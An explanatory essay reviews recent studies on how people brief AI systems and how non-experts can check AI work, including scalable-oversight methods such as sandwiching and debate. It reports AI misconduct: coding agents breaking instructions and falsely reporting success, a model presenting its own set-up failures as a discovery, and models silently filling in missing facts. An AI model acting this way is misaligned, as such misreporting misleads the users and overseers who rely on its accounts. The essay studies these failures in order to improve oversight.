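Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to imagine managing a team with a new member and describe a project that would keep the newcomer busy for a few months. Each participant spent 20 minutes writing for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing for an AI system. The participants were mostly software engineers and researchers at one large technology company, and all had used AI tools extensively. They chose their own projects, which included a musical instrument controlled by gestures and a home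 renovation.

The instructions for the AI system averaged 346 words, about twice as many as the 175 for the colleague. Both versions usually explained the project's purpose and goals. The AI versions added templates for the output, lists of sources to consult and rules about when to stop and report. The renovator told the AI system to check the city's building and planning departments. He would have left this out for a human professional, since he wouldn't hire one who didn't already know to do it.

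The participants expected an AI system to follow their words literally and to carry on when it should stop and ask. One engineer worried that if he just said to use a database, the system would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain. He would have trusted a colleague to see that the project needed something simpler. So participants tried to foresee the mistakes and rule them out.

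But they also said that people often start without a clear idea of what they want, and they wished the AI system would challenge their assumptions and help them write the specification. The engineer with the database wanted it to stop and ask, "what is it you really want?" Petridis and colleagues trace this tension to training that rewards models for following instructions, which has taught users to give commands. People who expect a system to start work at once have to decide what they want before they are ready.

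Participants wrote longer instructions for the AI partly out of distrust, but also because they wanted to spare their colleagues' time and assumed that a colleague already shared much of the background. A longer specification may still leave out just as much. The clinic manager, for example, could write a page about the layout of her booking screen without mentioning landlines. Nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show which details the AI system needed or which were still missing.

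Petridis and colleagues suggest that AI systems should show rough drafts, agree with the user when to check in, and do a small test run of the whole job first. The researchers have not tested these ideas, but a test run seems especially promising for uncovering local facts. If the clinic's system tried to process three surgical bookings from start to finish, somebody might notice that it never saw the hospital's letters.

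### Describing a preference or showing it

People could also give an AI system examples of their choices instead of a description. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two using choices between lotteries. The 267 subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them, and then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices from only their earlier choices, and another predicted them from only the written instructions.

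The subjects had a financial reason to write useful instructions. At the end, the researchers randomly picked one decision, made either by the subject or by an AI system on the subject's behalf, and paid out the lottery chosen in it. Subjects earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing.

| What the AI system received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
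| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The system did better with the choices than with the written instructions, but the three-point gap is less than half a question out of 13. More strikingly, the system needed only two choices to match the instructions, as long as those choices didn't come from the easy questions, where nearly everyone would choose the same lottery.

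The last row suggests that a written description can convey a preference well, but that people find it hard to write one. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the subjects'. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results held, but GPT-5.4's instructions predicted no better than the subjects' own.

Some preferences are particularly hard to put into words. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, the first preference means that

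u($30) > 0.8 × u($40)

where *u* is how much the person values an amount. Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40)

so the person should prefer the 25% chance of $30. Many people don't, and an instruction such as "play it safe" would describe only one of their two choices. The experiment gave each subject four opportunities to show inconsistencies of roughly this kind. Each one lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and from choices by 2.6.

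Subjects were poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang let people pick which AI system would act for them. Among those for whom one system worked better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

A lottery is much simpler than a booking system. The subjects could see every relevant fact and both options, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. The clinic manager hasn't bought 13 booking systems before, and choosing between two timetables wouldn't reveal that a third was possible or that some patients have landlines. The experiment therefore shows that people struggle to describe even a simple attitude to risk, but it doesn't show that examples can replace a specification for open-ended work.

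Examples might still help with a trade-off that has already been identified. The analyst could show the manager several pairs of sample weeks, with different waits for urgent and routine patients, and ask her to choose from each pair. If her choices contradicted her written policy, which of the two the AI followed might depend on the model. When written instructions and example choices favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

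### What models do with the gaps

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Prompts Don't Say* that leaving a requirement out of a prompt matters less if the model would meet it anyway. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They included ten of the 20 in their prompts and checked whether three models met the others without being told to.

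Yang and colleagues found that in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share of such cases was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. They say the models "guess" these requirements, but that slightly overstates what the models do, since a model that always starts with a summary hasn't inferred anything about the user.

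This partly fits the prediction that models will do better on general needs than on local facts, because formatting conventions are much the same everywhere. But a weather warning requires only general knowledge, and the models often left it out, so having the relevant knowledge is evidently not enough to make a model include it.

Unstated requirements were also less stable when developers updated a model. Compliance with about 5.9% of them fell by more than 20% from one version to another, nearly twice the rate for stated requirements. One update of GPT-4o made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. If the clinic's software relied on such a model, an update could remove something the manager liked but had never asked for, and she would have no test to catch it.

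Stating every requirement in the prompt didn't ensure that the models met them all. The models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. The models would have met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even if the prompts had left them out. These models are old, and newer ones may handle long lists better. A language model also suggested most of the requirements, which human annotators then filtered, so the percentages don't show what real users leave out.

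Several studies from 2026 start with a complete request and remove part of it. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents after removing or blurring the goal, the context or the constraints. Without a clear goal, the task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. Without clear constraints, the completion rate fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points.

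For the clinic, this means the more dangerous omission is also harder to notice. If the manager forgot to say what the software was for, the AI would probably get stuck or ask her. If she forgot to mention the medication review before surgery, she would probably get a working booking system that let patients on blood thinners go to surgery without the review.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports something similar for AI systems that research a question and write a report. Leaving one key detail out of a request often made the report cover less of what the user needed, while leaving out a preference usually mattered less. Citation accuracy did not change significantly, so a user who checked the citations would not learn from them that the report had left out something they needed.

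Models sometimes ask for missing information, but not reliably. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions from which the thing being asked about had been removed. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 34% of the time. When a model answered both the full and incomplete versions of a question, it was right only on the full version in 97 cases and right only on the incomplete version in 20.

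*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers an explanation. A careful reader can notice that a request is ambiguous because it contains the competing readings, but a request that lacks a fact may look clear, and a model can fill in a likely value without telling anyone. Users rarely know what information the model lacks. The clinic's rule about texting the number on file is an example of a request that lacks a fact.

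These results support the prediction that AI systems won't ask about everything people leave out. They don't show how much people leave out, because the researchers chose what to remove.

### Standards that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people experienced in building language-model software decide what counted as a good answer. Most worked on a task in which a model picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They graded its answers with a thumbs up or down, and a tool used their grades to choose automatic checks for the rest.

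The participants' standards changed as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether the model should list Nike when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call the pattern *criteria drift*. People had to grade some answers to find the criteria they needed for grading.

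This looks like constructed intent, but someone who accepts "most" after asking for "all" may have either understood the task better or lowered the standard to suit what the model could do. The participants also had at most 40 minutes to work on a task that most of them hadn't chosen. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, since each new batch of answers could change them again, but they didn't test this.

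Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the tool's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. However, most had asked for suggestions before grading anything or writing their own criteria, so the suggestions may have shaped what they wanted, or they may have already wanted it. The study therefore can't test the prediction that people move towards an AI system's suggestion when they see it first.

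In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to AI coding assistants in ordinary work, mostly on personal or early-stage projects. The developers rarely described a whole task at the start. They gave an instruction, looked at the result and refined or corrected it.

This fits the prediction that people will change what they ask for once they see a result, but it is a weaker test than it appears. Someone who knows exactly what she wants may still explain it bit by bit because that is easier than writing a long message. The prediction is also about people who have already answered careful questions, and nobody had asked these developers any.

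### Corrections during real coding work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with AI coding agents, which edit files and run programs themselves, from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, interrupted it or pushed back in about half of their prompts, while it stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Across the different agents, 59% of the code the agents wrote remained in what users saved to the project.

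Like churn in software projects, these figures have several causes, and users changing their goals seems to be a minor one. Baumann and colleagues classed users as "mind changers", who redirected the goal partway through, in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal and corrected the details. But a nitpicker may discover some of those details only after seeing the result. For example, the clinic manager could want fewer missed appointments throughout and still change her mind three times about the reminders.

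The sources disagree about how often the agent asks for clarification. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that in Anthropic's data, the agent paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues called the discrepancy with Anthropic's figures surprising. Developers who share their logs may differ from Anthropic's other users.

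In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding-agent sessions for breakdowns that developers had complained about. It identified 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. An important gap in the request contributed to 44% of the misreadings. One developer, for example, asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

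Misreadings that arose from such gaps therefore made up about 12% of all the breakdowns, far fewer than the broken instructions. This figure may understate the problem of unstated needs, because these logs, like the change logs of software projects, contain only what somebody noticed. They also leave out mistakes that a developer fixed without mentioning them in the chat. The language model couldn't identify a cause in 27% of the breakdowns.

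Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per message fell. Broken instructions and false reports of success came to make up a larger share of breakdowns, while faulty code and wrong technical diagnoses made up a smaller share. The share of misread intentions fell slightly overall, but Tang and colleagues found no clear trend when they looked separately at agents built into code editors and those run from a command line. So agents improved, but the figures don't show whether they got better at uncovering local facts.

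About 90% of the breakdowns only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and just 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. But in most of the cases that visibly ended in a fix, the developer had to object first. Those developers could see that something was wrong, which a clinic manager may not be able to do. The three log studies also share some of their data, so their evidence is not fully independent.

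Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model rated how well each person understood the task. People rated as novices achieved their goal, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

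In this study, people could count as experts on a task without knowing how to program. An accountant who had never used the programming language would qualify by knowing exactly which rules a script had to enforce. By that standard, the clinic manager could be an expert on appointments, and the receptionist probably more so. However, the model's expertise ratings depended partly on how precise people's directions were, so the result may partly mean that precise directions work better. Anthropic also measured success against what people had set out to do. A session that produced exactly the reminders the manager asked for would count as a success, even if older patients never received them.

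## Studies of non-experts checking AI work

When the clinic manager opens her booking software, she can see at once whether the screen is ugly or the 11:40 slot is missing. Suppose the AI system has also written a rule that warns doctors when a new prescription could react badly with a drug the patient already takes. The rule covers aspirin taken with warfarin, a common blood thinner, but omits several antibiotics that strengthen warfarin's effect. The manager tries the rule on a few patients, sees sensible warnings and approves it. A complete rule would have shown the same warnings for those patients, so her test could not reveal the omission.

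She has three ways to check the rule. She can run written tests, such as one confirming that warfarin and aspirin together set off a warning. She can use the software and judge the results herself. Or she can ask an expert, in this case a pharmacist. Whoever forgot the antibiotics when writing the rule will probably forget them again when writing the tests. The pharmacist would notice the omission, but might not know that one of the doctors writes prescriptions on paper and types them in at the end of the day. The manager knows this and could see that the warnings would reach him too late.

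### What written tests miss

Programmers rely on written tests more than people in most professions do, and one well-known set, SWE-bench Verified, shows how such tests can go wrong. It contains 500 problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each problem is a fault that somebody reported and a programmer fixed. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

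OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, so a high score might partly reflect memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" option that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

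The other reason is that many of the tests were bad. OpenAI took 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that didn't matter, such as a particular name for a new function, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, they checked for something the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three together and the tests covered all three.

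The 138 problems were hard, so they were more likely than most to have flaws. Still, the roughly 82 flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole set, and three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI included it.

A test that requires a particular function name checks for something no client needs. The tests for all three faults are more realistic, since the function's maintainers did want all three fixed. But they were unfair to the model because nobody had told it this, just as the clinic manager is unfair to her programmers when she forgets to mention the landlines.

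Work that passes tests may also be work that people would reject. In an open-source project, *maintainers* decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on their abilities.

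The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models have shown they can write correct code, and that the question now is whether they can write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change must pass hidden tests and satisfy a list of criteria written by maintainers, including whether it follows the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2.

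Bug reports seldom contain such criteria. A maintainer usually applies them while reading a change, and may never have written them down before a benchmark designer asked. So people can put at least some unwritten standards into words when they know the work well and have a particular task in front of them. The clinic manager could probably do this for the front desk but couldn't do it for the code, even though bad code will cause her problems later, when somebody has to change it.

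### What experts notice

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has graded models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results from November. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A client comparing their published scores could not have known that Epoch's staff would find one much better than the other.

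Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help. The best two models met 65% of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call that "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

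Two of the failures involved standards that a brief might well leave out. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, which showed the house style, and asked for a new one. The model did not pick up the style from the examples and crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. A human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

In the other case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Few people would think to tell a researcher not to mistake a fault in the set-up for a discovery. The clinic manager could have spotted the cluttered chart, but she would probably have believed this finding.

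Asking the model to judge its own work might not have helped her either. In the November round, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

These results may slightly understate what models can do at Epoch, because the group had dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. That left only tasks that models still failed.

Experts can also grade work on a client's behalf. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered, and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 had reached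 15.8% by July 2026. Because the evaluators didn't commission the projects, they can recognise professional quality more easily than they can tell whether the work suited a particular client.

### Putting a model between a non-expert and an expert

Someone running a small clinic can't hire an expert for every question, and there may be no human experts to hire for the most capable future systems. Researchers working on this problem, called *scalable oversight*, look for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

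One way to study the problem is *sandwiching*, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles. A non-expert has a goal but can neither do the task nor check it unaided. A model could do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. An expert stays out of the work and scores the result. The aid works if it helps the non-expert get a result nearly as good as an expert supervisor would. Because an expert can score the results, researchers can test methods now that they hope will still work when nobody can.

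In an early experiment of this kind in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions with the help of a chatbot. The participants did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it, and reported using tactics such as cross-examining the chatbot and asking it for particular facts.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this result. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, which is less often the case with newer models. The explanation doesn't cover Bowman's reading comprehension test, where people may have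 contributed skills the model lacked.

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people were unlikely to know the answers to. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers had arranged that GPT-3.5, asked directly, would be right on exactly three of each person's four questions, but told participants only that it was right most of the time. They also told participants which tactics Bowman's participants had found useful.

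People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone got 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for especially good questioning, but this made no significant difference.

A little arithmetic shows why beating the model is hard. Let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the checker corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the checker spoils. The checker's accuracy is

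a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

and this is higher than *a* only if

(1 − a) × c > a × s

When the AI is right 75% of the time, checking improves accuracy only if *c* is more than three times *s*. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, so *c* was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they spoiled about 18% of its right answers, so *c* was only about twice *s*. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, *c* would have to be more than 19 times *s*, so even a fairly good checker could do more harm than good by overruling it.

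Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the person, the pair usually did worse than the AI.

If the manager doubted the AI even slightly more often when it was wrong, she could still use her doubts to decide when to ring the pharmacist, without having to overrule anyone. The experiment scored people's final answers, so it didn't measure how useful their doubts would have been for deciding when to ask an expert.

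In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Even people who had advice on questioning the model had to think of suitable questions themselves. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent, or that deceives people competently. The AI system that left out the antibiotics might give the clinic manager the same incomplete list however she asked.

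### Hearing both sides

If non-experts struggle to think of the right questions, another AI could raise the objections for them. In a *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. One copy might tell the manager that the drug rule is complete, and the other would have an incentive to bring up the antibiotics, so she wouldn't need to know beforehand that they mattered. But the method depends on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones on average.

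Early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign, and half the time that answer is wrong. According to Recchia and colleagues, Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that when the adviser was a stronger model, judges agreed with it more often and therefore became less accurate.

That is a good reason to worry about persuasive AI, but we can learn little from it about whether debate would help the manager in ordinary use, because nobody assigns her AI system to defend a wrong answer half the time. If the system chooses its own answers and gets 75% right, she can reach 75% by always agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested a version of this harder comparison, which researchers call *open consultancy*. In their first experiment, half of the participants read model-written arguments for both answers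 before talking to GPT-3.5.

Those who read both arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they did no better than the model alone. They were right more often than the others when the model was wrong. But they also trusted the model less when it was right, so their probability estimates were slightly less accurate on average. That might well be acceptable to the clinic, since an unnecessary call to the pharmacist does much less harm than a missed interaction.

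Other studies have found clearer benefits. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) selected some people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and others who were sceptical of it, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. These judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. When a single adviser disagreed with what judges already believed, the judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. It fell furthest, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among judges who had started with mainstream views. Many of them had presumably been right until the adviser persuaded them otherwise.

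People judging claims about COVID-19 could draw on years of news coverage, but the manager has nothing comparable for warfarin. Debate may help most when the judge knows enough to recognise a good point but wouldn't have thought of it herself.

Many researchers save money by using a weaker AI model in place of a human judge, but the model's behaviour may not tell us much about people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 was given either sound or mistaken beliefs before it judged. Overall, it was no more accurate after debates than after hearing a single adviser. Debate mostly strengthened whatever the model already believed. In two versions of the debate, judges with sound beliefs gained 2.0 and 7.6 percentage points of accuracy, while those with mistaken beliefs lost 5.1 and 9.1.

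None of this covers an adviser that has learned to persuade people. Recchia and colleagues mention Fabien Roger's proposal for a tougher comparison, in which developers train the single adviser by rewarding it whenever an evaluator finds its answer convincing. They didn't run this comparison, but they agree that the training would make the adviser harder to beat. The training would also be closer to how a commercial system might develop if its makers rewarded it for pleasing clinic managers.

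Debate and similar scalable oversight methods are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Knowing what to look up

Perhaps participants in the first experiment did badly because they had only about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in a second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers and gave each 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

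Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, so they didn't have to know what to ask. One item asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 suggested looking up "klaku" and "krixa", the two words that differed between the sentences. For every wrong answer, experts confirmed that at least one of the questions seemed likely to point a non-expert in a helpful direction.

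Having the research questions made no difference overall. People with them got 73% right, and people without them got 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the questions did slightly worse, but this did not happen in the second wave. Often fewer than half of the six questions were helpful, so people may have spent their 20 minutes on the unhelpful ones.

Researching online made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what people already believe. Participants had seen GPT-4's answer before they started searching and knew it was usually right.

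This fits the prediction that extra time will help non-experts only a little with flaws that a specialist would recognise. But a legal question with two possible answers is different from a finished product, and these people had no stake in the answer beyond their pay. A closer test would be to plant an error like the missing antibiotics in software that people had commissioned for their own use, then compare how often they and a specialist found it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old. Newer models might write better research questions, but they would also be right more often, so their answers would be harder to improve on.

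### Asking before the work is done

Zhou and colleagues try to involve the non-expert earlier, when she is deciding what to build and has no result to judge yet. Their system divides a website into a tree of small decisions and asks about them one branch at a time. The user picks or ranks options instead of describing what she wants, and she can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each part, the system summarises her preferences and revises the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a requirements document, which a grader compares with a list of what the user wanted.

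The main test used 37 cases based on real websites, with AI models as both user and grader. The table shows the share of requirements that the documents met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Closed questions gave the best results for every model, but for Claude they beat asking nothing by only two points. Free conversation did worse than no conversation for two of the three models. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's gain from closed questions over free conversation. That figure doesn't fit well with the scores they give for the five parts of the document. If the parts count equally, the gain is closer to 31%.

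The method also needs testing with more people. One non-expert worked through ten cases using a list of requirements the researchers supplied, and the documents improved as this person answered more questions. Answering from a list is easier than answering as a client who is still deciding what she wants.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised its average score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding rewards based on the list of requirements raised it to 55.9%. A drawback of the penalty is that a client may say she doesn't care when she hasn't yet understood why something matters.

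"Don't know" may be the more useful answer. The clinic manager would have to choose it if asked which antibiotics should set off a warning for patients on warfarin, and the clinic could then send that question to a pharmacist. Zhou and colleagues say their method isn't meant for safety-critical work, where experts still need to oversee the result. The manager can at least use it to find out which questions need an expert, but only if the system asks those questions.
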